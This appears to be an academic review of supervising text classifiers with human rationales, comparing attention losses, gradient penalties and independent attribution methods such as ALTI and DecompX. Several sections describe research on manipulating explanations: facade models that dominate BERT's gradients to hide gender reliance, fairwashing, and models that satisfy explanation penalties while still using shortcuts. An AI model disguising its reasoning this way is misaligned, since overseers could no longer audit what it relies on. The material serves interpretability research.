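A network can satisfy an attention loss without relying more on the marked words, but ordinary training on human rationales won't necessarily produce such a network. Wiegreffe and Pinter rewarded their models for keeping the same predictions, and Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to words that the models almost had to use. In rationale supervision, the classification loss rewards only correct labels, so a model can change how it reaches them.

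The gradient of the attention loss also leaves open whether the loss constrains what the model computes. It reaches all the layers below the supervised layer and the supervised layer's query and key matrices, but not that layer's value matrix or the classification head. Training could mostly adjust the query and key matrices, which in BERT's top layer have about 1.2 million weights, roughly 1% of the network. This would redirect attention without changing the vectors it averages. Training could instead change the lower layers, and with them the information in those vectors.

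Stacey and colleagues found that supervising attention in the top layer also shifted attention in the unsupervised layer below, which shows that the loss affects more than the attention weights it is applied to. The lower layer may be gathering more evidence from the words people marked, or it may be moving other information into them.

Misleading attention can also arise without any loss that encourages it. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studied tasks in which the label depends on only one small part of the input. Ordinary training sometimes produced accurate models whose attention failed to identify that part. Methods that encourage sparse attention, concentrated on a few parts of the input, helped.

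Training probably favours working around the attention loss most when the data contain a strong shortcut. An unmarked feature that predicts almost every label is nearly as useful for classification as the pronouns were in the gender task, and using it lowers the classification loss. But the marked words also predict the label, so the model has an alternative that the penalised models lacked. Whether it uses the shortcut or the marked words depends on the data, the network and how training goes, and the attention loss can be low in either case.

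## Whether a gradient penalty constrains what the model computes

An attention loss doesn't constrain every route that information can take to the output. A gradient covers all of them because it measures how the output responds to the input through the whole network. But it measures the response to a tiny change at a single point, while reliance on a word concerns the response to a large change, such as removing or replacing the word. The output can be almost flat around the input and still change completely when the word is removed.

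### A steep model with a small gradient

Let $x$ be 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose that the model gives some label the probability

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-0.5)}}, \qquad f'(x) = k\,f(x)\,(1-f(x))$$

The number $k$ sets how steeply the probability rises around $x = 0.5$.

| $k$ | Gradient at $x = 1$ | Fall in probability when the word is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.235 | 0.245 |
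| 3 | 0.447 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 |

The model relies on the word slightly more with $k = 20$ than with $k = 10$, but its squared gradient is more than 5,000 times smaller with $k = 20$. A gradient penalty would also be much larger for $k = 1$ than for $k = 20$, although the model relies on the word least with $k = 1$.

The gradient at $x = 1$ peaks when $k$ is about 3.1. Below that value, the penalty pushes $k$ down and the model relies less on the word, but above it the penalty pushes $k$ up. If the word predicts the label in the training data, the classification loss also pushes $k$ up, so a model that is already confident can reduce both losses by becoming steeper.

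Ross and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it uses log probabilities, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the model is confident. In the example, the penalty would be roughly proportional to $k^2$ for large $k$. But the flat step can also be inside the network. Suppose a hidden unit computes $f(x)$ with $k = 20$ and the label's score is $10(f(x) - 0.5)$. At $x = 1$ the gradient of the score is only 0.009, and using log probabilities doesn't make it larger. Removing the word still changes the score from 5 to −5 and the probability from 0.993 to 0.007.

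### A second network that dominates the gradients

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, built text models whose gradients point to the wrong words. They fine-tuned BERT on a task as usual and then trained a smaller transformer, which they call a facade model, with the loss

$$L_g = -\lambda_g \sum_{j \in A} a_j - H(g), \qquad a_i = \frac{\lvert \nabla_{x_i} L \cdot x_i \rvert}{\sum_j \lvert \nabla_{x_j} L \cdot x_j \rvert}$$

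Here $A$ is the set of tokens that the gradients should highlight, either the first word of the text or all its stopwords, and $a_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total attribution. $H(g)$ is the entropy of the facade model's predictions, which is highest when they are uniform across labels. The facade model therefore learns to have large gradients on irrelevant words and to give every label the same probability.

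Wang and colleagues then added the outputs of the two networks. The sum makes nearly the same predictions as BERT, because the facade model favours no label. The gradient of the sum is the sum of the two gradients, and the facade model's is much larger. A function can have a large gradient yet barely change the output if it rises and falls quickly. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. To hide the trick, they merged the weights layer by layer into one network, which is the same size as the larger version of BERT and runs on BERT's code.

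Wang and colleagues tested sentiment classification on SST, natural language inference, question answering, and an occupation task (surgeon or other physician) like the one Pruthi and colleagues used. The merged models, which combine the original model with a facade model, made the same prediction as the originals 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% for inference. The table shows how often the first word had the highest attribution before and after adding a facade model that favours it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added.

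| Task | Input times gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Inference | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Occupation | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

Accuracy on the three classification tasks changed by at most half a point, whether the facade model favoured first words or stopwords. In question answering, the stopword version lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

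Two other gradient-based analyses also gave misleading results. Input reduction repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring token while the prediction stays the same, so the remaining tokens should be the important ones. With the stopword facade, the share of stopwords among the remaining tokens rose from 21.7% to 61.5% for sentiment and from 16.0% to 63.1% for inference, but only from 24.2% to 28.1% for question answering. HotFlip uses gradients to find word replacements that change the prediction. With the original model, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of the sentiment examples. With the first-word facade, it took two replacements to change the prediction for about the same share, because HotFlip usually used the first replacement on the first word.

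As in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, the occupation data encouraged the model to use gender. Before the merger, the average gender pronoun had 15% more attribution than the average token. Afterwards it had 56% less, although accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.5%. For this test, Wang and colleagues reused the facade model from the sentiment task instead of training a new one.

Integrated gradients were much more robust, because they depend on how much the output changes between the baseline and the input, which the facade model barely affects. Wang and colleagues also expect perturbation methods such as SHAP to be unaffected, since these don't use gradients.

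Whether the same trick would satisfy an attribution penalty depends on how the penalty measures attribution. Suppose a model's scores are 0.05 for a question mark and 0.02 for "hate", so the question mark has 71% of the total. A facade model that adds 10 to the score for "hate" cuts that share to 0.5%, which would nearly satisfy a loss on rescaled attributions, like the one in *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation*. But the question mark's score is still 0.05, so a penalty on its absolute size, like that of Ross and colleagues, would be as large as before. To reduce that penalty while still relying on the question mark, the model has to flatten its response around the input, as in the sigmoid example, or add a component whose gradient cancels the original gradient.

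### Why the predictions leave the gradients free

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that any classifier's gradients can be changed substantially without changing its predictions on the data, provided that the data occupy only a small part of the input space. If the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, the classifier's outputs on the data determine its gradient along the surface but not in the other $D - d$ directions. For any target gradients, another classifier exists that has the same outputs on the data and matches the target, up to rescaling, with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$.

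Their simplest example is a bank that decides on loans with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add $1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$ to the score without changing any decision, because this quantity is zero for every applicant. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, and an explanation based on them makes gender look as if it hardly matters.

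The argument is even stronger for text because a word can't change gradually into another, so the texts in a dataset are isolated points in the space of word vectors. For any finite set of points, a smooth function can have any chosen outputs and gradients at those points. The classification loss therefore doesn't directly limit the gradients, and any limit has to come from the network's architecture and the way it trains.

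In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made hard-to-see changes to images without changing the network. They could make the explanation for a picture of a dog almost match that for a picture of a cat, while every class probability stayed nearly constant. This worked for six attribution methods, including integrated gradients.

They trace the problem to curvature. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction. In networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, the surface has kinks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant, so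 the attribution jumps at each kink while the prediction barely changes. BERT's activation function is smooth, so its attributions don't jump, but they can still change quickly.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the model instead of the images. They fine-tuned a single network on a classification loss plus a penalty on its explanations, which makes their work closer to rationale supervision. One version of the penalty was the mean squared difference between the explanation and a fixed mask, such as the border of the image. This is the kind of loss that pulls attributions towards human rationales, except for the choice of mask.

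Another version of the penalty lowered the scores of the pixels that the original model's Grad-CAM explanation had ranked highest. Grad-CAM combines gradients and activations at the last convolutional layer. In one network, this penalty worked on 98.3% of 10,000 validation images by the paper's criterion, and accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.1%. Heo, Joo and Moon then removed pixels from the images in the order the original explanation ranked them. The original and fine-tuned models' predictions deteriorated almost identically, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still used the same parts of the image. Removing pixels in the order of the new explanation worsened predictions less than removing them at random.

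Their intuition is that two decision boundaries can separate the same examples equally well but pass them at different angles. Changing the angle changes the gradient, but it doesn't change accuracy as long as each example stays on the same side of the boundary.

### From deliberate manipulation to ordinary training

All these models and images were designed to produce misleading explanations. Like the experiments on deceptive attention, they show that a model can satisfy a penalty while its explanation differs from what it relies on, but not that training without that aim produces such a gap. Wang and colleagues trained the facade model separately and used a construction that preserved BERT's predictions. When they tried to manipulate a text model's gradients directly, as Heo, Joo and Moon did with images, accuracy dropped noticeably in preliminary experiments. Gradient descent may therefore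 not easily find text models that stay accurate while their gradients mislead.

There is some evidence that a model can satisfy a gradient penalty and still depend on the penalized feature, even when nobody has trained it to mislead. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023), a small network learns to classify points in a plane, with a penalty on the gradient in the vertical direction. Because the penalty applies only at the training points, the decision boundary is nearly vertical at each of them but bends in between, so moving a point up or down can still change its class. With strong weight decay, which keeps the weights small and the function smooth, the bends disappear.

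Heo, Piratla and colleagues also analyse this mathematically for a regression model called a Gaussian process. They set the gradient for an irrelevant feature to exactly zero at every training point and derive a lower bound on how much the output still changes with that feature elsewhere. The bound shrinks only as the prior assumptions favour smoother functions. This supports the intuition, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in BERT, which is a transformer rather than a Gaussian process.

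In a side experiment closer to text classification in practice, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the input times gradient of every token, to make its gradients easier to overwhelm. A model can't classify sentiment without relying on any of the words, so accuracy would have collapsed if the penalty had removed that reliance. With the first-word facade added, the model still got 92.4% right, compared with 92.7% for ordinary BERT. The penalised gradient was that of the loss for the predicted label, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain. The model may therefore have reduced the penalty largely by becoming more confident, as in the sigmoid example.

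Gradient penalties can still help. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, planted a shortcut in IMDB film reviews and measured accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst. A gradient penalty on the shortcut raised this accuracy from 0.1% to 64.7%, though with a standard deviation of 20 points between runs. Such a large improvement is hard to explain unless the model came to depend less on the shortcut. Better methods reached 83.0% on the same data, so the ordinary penalty had solved only part of the problem.

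The most direct test of honest training uses images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, and a colour cast over the whole image. They trained with two gradient losses, one penalising attribution outside the clothing and the other matching the attribution map to its outline. The share of attribution on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points, even though they chose the strength of each loss to do well on that test.

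These losses improved the models' explanations far more than their behaviour. The two numbers are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but the same pattern appeared when Dembinsky and colleagues tested the models on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. The gradient losses shifted the models towards the clothing less, and less consistently, than training on images with everything else removed. The gap narrowed with the colour cast, because removing the background doesn't remove a tint from the clothing.

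On balance, a gradient penalty that isn't designed to disguise a model's reliance on a shortcut seems to reduce that reliance, but by less than the change in the gradients suggests. The difference probably varies a good deal with the model and the shortcut, and there is still little evidence for text models.

### Smoother models

The most obvious remedy is to limit how steep the model is. In the sigmoid example, the gradient and the effect of removal nearly agree when $k = 1$. If a network's gradient changes slowly everywhere, a gradient that is small at the input stays small for some distance around it.

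Weight decay is the usual way to make a model smoother, but it also smooths the model's response to useful features. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only in non-cancerous cases, Heo, Piratla and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. They attribute this kind of loss to excessive smoothing, which the penalty itself can increase.

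Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, only when calculating the explanation. This makes the explanation much harder to manipulate. A training penalty calculated this way would constrain a smoothed copy of the network instead of the network that makes the predictions.

According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), penalising curvature directly requires approximating second derivatives, which takes too much time and memory for large models. The paper proposes training choices that reduce curvature indirectly.

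### Attributions that span larger changes

Another remedy is to penalise the full change in the model's output when a word is removed, as Kennedy and colleagues did with occlusion scores. In the sigmoid example, this score would be 0.987 for $k = 10$ and 0.9999 for $k = 20$, so making the model steeper would not reduce the penalty.

Integrated gradients from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ give the same two values if the calculation is exact. With a finite number of steps, the calculation can miss much of the change in a steep enough model's output, because the change falls between the points evaluated. For $k = 100$, ten evenly spaced steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, give a score of 0.13, although removing the word lowers the output by almost 1. Fifty steps give 0.998. Liu and Avci's use of 10 steps instead of 50 shortens training but may therefore miss such changes.

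Integrated gradients also move all the words towards the baseline together, which isn't the same as removing one. For example, suppose the output for two words is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1(2x_2 - 1)$. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for the first word runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero, so its attribution is zero. Yet removing that word alone changes the output from 1 to 0. When Wang and colleagues combined a facade model with their penalised BERT, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of the sentiment examples, up from 2.8% with ordinary BERT. For the inference examples, the figure was only 5.6%.

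SmoothGrad covers a smaller neighbourhood, and the evidence on it conflicts. Heo, Joo and Moon could change SmoothGrad's explanations convincingly only by losing about 10 points of top-5 accuracy. Wang and colleagues' facade models changed them with almost no loss of accuracy, perhaps because those models have large gradients over a wider region than SmoothGrad's noise covers. As a training penalty on the IMDB reviews, SmoothGrad raised worst-group accuracy from 64.7% to 68.6%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

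Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient in a whole region around the input:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \left\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\rVert$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\xi$ is a change of size less than $\epsilon$ to the irrelevant features. If the gradient for these features never exceeds $\delta$ in the region, a change to them within the region can't move the output by more than $\delta$ times the size of the change. An ordinary gradient penalty doesn't guarantee this, because it controls the gradient at the input but not how the gradient changes.

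The size of the region matters. In the sigmoid example with $k = 20$, the largest gradient is only 0.007 within 0.1 of $x = 1$ but approaches 5 within 0.5. For text, the guarantee would cover replacing one word with another only if the region reached from the first word's vector to the second's.

Finding the true maximum gradient is impractical in a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it. Taking the largest gradient among random samples gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% on the IMDB reviews, and searching for a large one by gradient steps gave 83.0%. Both methods can miss the maximum. A third method calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient. It did best on the decoy digits, but Ghitu and colleagues report no result for it on text.

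### Training on perturbed inputs

A model can also learn directly that irrelevant features shouldn't matter. Heo, Piratla and colleagues change those features during training and require the model to keep giving the right label:

$$L = \ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\kappa$ limits the change to each feature. This loss is computed from predictions rather than from an explanation, so a flat gradient at $x$ doesn't keep it low if the prediction changes nearby. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in each of three image datasets. In the second and third rows from the bottom, the perturbations are either random or chosen by a search for the most harmful ones.

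| Training | Digits with a decoy | Diseased leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random perturbations | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Harmful perturbations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Harmful perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On the digits, where half of each image was a decoy that gave away the label, combining the gradient penalty with a perturbation method did far better than using either alone. The gradients suggest that the two methods complement each other. With the penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the real digit, because the penalty had flattened both. The perturbation method, which trains against guaranteed limits on the output, left a much larger gradient of 6.7 on the decoy, but this was only 5%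 of the gradient on the digit.

Perturbations work less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo, Piratla and colleagues prove this for a linear model with one slightly noisy relevant feature and $D$ irrelevant ones that each reveal the answer. After training with random noise on the irrelevant features, their combined weight is still $D/(D+K)$, where $K$ increases as the relevant feature becomes less noisy. With $K = 10$, one irrelevant feature gets 9% of the weight, but 90 together get 90%. A long film review can have more than 400 unmarked tokens, though few are likely to be shortcuts.

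Removing the irrelevant part is a cruder version of the same idea. In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on the clothing alone as well as on the full images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut stopped working, three times the best gain from a gradient loss. For text, one could similarly train on the marked words alone or replace unmarked words with others. Both methods give the model examples of the large changes that define reliance, but they depend more heavily on the rationale being complete. If the annotator left out a word needed to determine the label, the model has to learn to predict the label without it.

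## What independent attribution methods show

Training can move the supervised attribution towards the human rationales, and people tend to like the result. But a network can satisfy an attention loss or a gradient penalty without relying more on the marked words. To find out whether this happens in ordinary training, researchers examine the trained models with independent attributions, which were not used in the loss.

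### People prefer the supervised explanations

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compares two convolutional networks on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews. Both networks turn each sentence into a vector and classify the review from a weighted sum of these vectors. One learned its sentence weights without rationales. The other learned from 1,800 annotated reviews to predict the probability that a sentence belongs to a human rationale, and it uses that probability as the sentence's weight. On 200 test reviews, accuracy was 88.5% for the network trained without rationales and 90.0% for the one trained with them.

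Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the two networks' highlights on the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Each worker saw two copies of a review, each with one network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. At least two workers who had passed a control question had to agree. They preferred the supervised network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised network's for 20%, and rated the rest equal. Workers still preferred the unsupervised network's sentences to three random ones, by 57% to 16%. In the examples that Strout and colleagues print, the unsupervised network's highlights tend to describe the plot, while the supervised network's highlights are verdicts such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

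All three accounts predict this preference. The loss rewards highlights that resemble human ones, and the workers judged only whether the highlights supported the label. They could not tell whether the network had used the highlighted sentences. A person who had never seen the network could have chosen sentences that supported the label just as well.

When both networks misclassified a review, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised one more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. This side observation bears more directly on reliance, because sentences that drive a network's decisions should support the wrong label when the network is wrong. Strout and colleagues consider the sample too small for a conclusion. A workaround is also harder in their network than in BERT, because each vector in the weighted sum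 represents a single sentence and contains nothing from the others.

### Attention moves and the other attributions mostly don't

Ferreira and colleagues ran the most thorough test on a transformer. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, a BERT-style encoder that accepts long texts, on the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2, the two-class version of SST. The explanation loss was the mean absolute error between an attribution and the rationale, with $\lambda = 1$. They trained separate models using top-layer attention, attention rollout and input times gradient as the attribution, with 15 random seeds for each.

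They then examined every model with these three methods and two more, ALTI and DecompX, that were too slow to use in training. ALTI estimates how much each vector in one layer contributes to each vector in the next, and combines these estimates across layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into one part per input token and carries the parts up through the network. One version of DecompX stops at the final CLS vector, and the other continues through the classification head to the label scores.

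The table gives the plausibility AUC on the SST development set, out of 100. Each column is a method of examining the model, and each row is a way of training it.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX to CLS | DecompX to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Loss on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
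| Loss on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Loss on input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

The results match what the display account predicts. Supervising attention more than doubled the AUC of attention itself, but the AUCs of rollout, input times gradient and both versions of DecompX stayed within 0.3 points of their values for the unsupervised model.

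The attention AUC rose mainly in the top layer, from 36 to 79. It rose from 37 to 45 in the layer below and from 32 to 33 in the one below that. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its less plausible computation in the lower layers, where the loss doesn't reach it.

They also compared the rankings directly, using Kendall's tau. Two unsupervised models with different seeds disagree somewhat, which shows how much change to expect by chance. With ALTI, the average tau was 0.75 between two unsupervised models and 0.72 between an unsupervised and an attention-supervised one. With DecompX to the label, the corresponding values were 0.50 and 0.53. Supervision therefore changed these rankings about as much as a new seed would. For the attention rankings, tau fell from 0.57 to −0.06, which means almost no agreement remained.

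ALTI's AUC is the exception. It rose by 5.5 points with supervision, about twice the standard deviation between seeds, which is too much to attribute to chance with 15 seeds in each condition. The rise comes from the last two layers, because ALTI's AUC calculated up to the tenth layer was 41 both with and without supervision.

The model may have begun to gather slightly more from the marked words at the very end. But ALTI's calculation includes the top layer's attention weights, so its score may partly reflect the trained attribution. DecompX also uses those weights, and its score did not change, so it is hard to be sure which explanation is right. Ferreira and colleagues also trained a model on the attention loss alone, without any labels, and its ALTI score rose to 78.2 although it had never learned to classify sentiment. A higher ALTI score is therefore poor evidence that the label depends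 more on the marked words.

The exception nearly disappears on new data. Few sentiment datasets have rationales, and ALTI and DecompX need too much time or memory for long reviews, so Ferreira and colleagues made a test set of 50 short Yelp reviews. They marked rationales in five examples by hand, had a Llama 3 model draft rationales for the 50 reviews, and corrected its output. Supervising attention raised the AUC of attention on these reviews from 51.9 to 69.7 and the AUC of ALTI from 66.2 to 67.4, while the AUC of input times gradient fell from 51.5 to 50.7.

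### Forcing the model to satisfy a loss on rollout

The model trained on rollout differs because its own trained attribution hardly changed (27.9 to 28.7). It left the explanation loss unsatisfied more than it worked around it. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, that loss fell to 0.032 for rollout and 0.030 for attention. When they trained on both losses together, it fell only to 0.064 and 0.040, respectively.

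Because rollout covers all 12 layers, a model can't improve it much by redirecting attention in the top layer alone, and the classification loss penalizes changes in lower layers that make the labels harder to predict. The researchers also limited the improvement by considering only values of $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 1.4 and choosing the settings with the lowest classification loss. In a separate experiment with values up to 100, a large enough $\lambda$ brought the rollout loss down to its minimum, but the classification loss rose as the rollout loss fell. Minimizing the attention loss took a smaller $\lambda$ and raised the classification loss less.

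To find out what happens when a model really does satisfy the loss, they turned it into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L_{\text{expl}}$ is the explanation loss and $b$ is a bound close to the lowest value the network can reach. Gradient descent can't impose such a constraint directly, so the program solves a relaxed version:

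$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\, \min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mu\left(L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) - b\right)$$

The multiplier $\mu$ has the same role as $\lambda$ but changes during training. It grows while the explanation loss is above the bound and shrinks once the loss is below it. From each run, Ferreira and colleagues kept the model with the lowest classification loss among those whose explanation loss on validation data was less than 1.1 times the bound. None of the models from ordinary joint training would have met this limit.

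| Constraint on | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX to CLS | DecompX to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no rationales) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Constraining attention brought it very close to the human rationales, but DecompX attributions moved slightly away from them. The earlier result was therefore not just due to weak supervision. Strengthening a loss on one layer's attention made that attention match the rationales better, with no clear sign that the model relied more on the words they mark.

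Constraining rollout changed the whole network, and every independent method showed the change. The effect begins near the input. In the fifth layer, constraining rollout raised DecompX's AUC from 37 to 79, while constraining attention left it at 37. This is good evidence for the first half of the reliance account, that a loss can make a model rely more on the words people marked.

Input times gradient falls in between. Its own AUC rose by 31 points, but the AUC of DecompX attributions to the label rose by only 3. This fits the evidence from images that a gradient penalty changes the gradients more than it changes the model. Training was also unstable. Only about one seed in three reached low values on both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to get 15 usable ones.

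### More plausible attributions did not mean better classification

The second half of the reliance account is that models generalise better because they use the marked words. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, with the standard deviation across seeds. All the models were trained on SST, and the last four columns give results on out-of-distribution tests. The film reviews come from Zaidan and colleagues, and IMDB is a separate collection.

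| Training | SST test | Film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Loss on attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Loss on rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Loss on input times gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
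| Constraint on attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constraint on rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constraint on input times gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Ordinary attention supervision raised the average slightly on all four unfamiliar datasets, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Going by the reported spreads, only the gain on Yelp is more than two standard errors from zero.

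Much of the gain from attention supervision comes from having fewer runs that generalise badly and pull the average down. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points as the average rose by 2.1. Ferreira and colleagues see this as one of the merits of the training. A loss that mainly prevents bad runs seems to fit the regularisation account better than the reliance account. Training on the rationales may steer models with unlucky seeds away from shortcuts, but then DecompX might be expected to show some shift. The experiment had no random-token control that could settle the matter.

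The loss on rollout produced gains on three of the four datasets that were close to those from the loss on attention, but it barely changed any of the attributions, including rollout itself. This also suggests that the models didn't improve by relying much more on the marked words.

The models that did come to rely more on those words classified worse on every dataset. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that relying heavily on plausible words harms performance on new data. The rollout results support a weaker conclusion. F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the unfamiliar datasets, so the constraint made the model a worse classifier overall but didn't make it generalise especially badly. The model did generalise badly when the constraint was applied to input times gradient. F1 then fell by 2.8 points on SST and 15.2 on the film reviews, with enormous differences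 between seeds.

In these experiments, plausibility could not help someone choose among trained models when no data from the new source were available. Ferreira and colleagues plotted F1 on each new dataset against F1 and plausibility on SST, measuring plausibility with several attribution methods and three ranking scores, and found no clear relationship. Plausibility on the new data did not predict F1 there either.

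### Noisy rationales, one model and one task

The fall in F1 under the rollout constraint may be due more to the targets than to the idea of using human reasons. The SST rationales come from a rule, not from people marking their reasons. The loss also pushes the model toward equal weight on every marked word and none on the rest, which is stricter than anything the reliance account requires. A model may need an unmarked "but" or "although" to work out how the marked words fit together. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the rationales may leave out words that predict the label, and that a loss on attention may force the network to gather information in an awkward way. A looser bound or better rationales might reduce F1 less.

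They used one pretrained model and one task. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently because their questions concern the method itself, but this seems too confident. An ordinary model already scores 94 on sentiment, so the rationales have few errors to correct. Natural language inference would be a harder test of the display account, since a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone and the rationales can direct it to the premise.

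### How far attribution methods can be trusted as witnesses

More generally, the independent methods may themselves be wrong. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) compared attribution methods on 500 test examples from each of five datasets, using three trained copies of each model. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the average tau was 0.05 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. Two approximations of SHAP, one built on each of these methods, had an average tau of 0.04. For a recurrent network on the same data, the two figures were 0.87 and 0.81.

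If established methods disagree this much about a transformer, a low correlation with one of them can't show that attention is wrong. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against judging attention explanations by their agreement with other methods, the test Jain and Wallace had used. They also show that tau can exaggerate disagreement. For one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01, because tau gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones.

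Attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this explains more of the disagreement than differences in quality do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same baseline before treating a disagreement as real. A change in the model could therefore appear in ALTI but not in DecompX without either method being wrong.

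The choice of attribution method also affects plausibility. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), two perturbation methods agreed better with human labels than two gradient methods. AUCs of 51 for input times gradient and 59 for ALTI are therefore weak evidence of how human-like a model's reasons are.

The main comparison in Ferreira and colleagues' study mostly avoids these problems. It applies DecompX to models with and without supervision and tests whether the attributions have moved towards the human marks, rather than whether they agree with attention. A constant bias in DecompX therefore largely cancels out.

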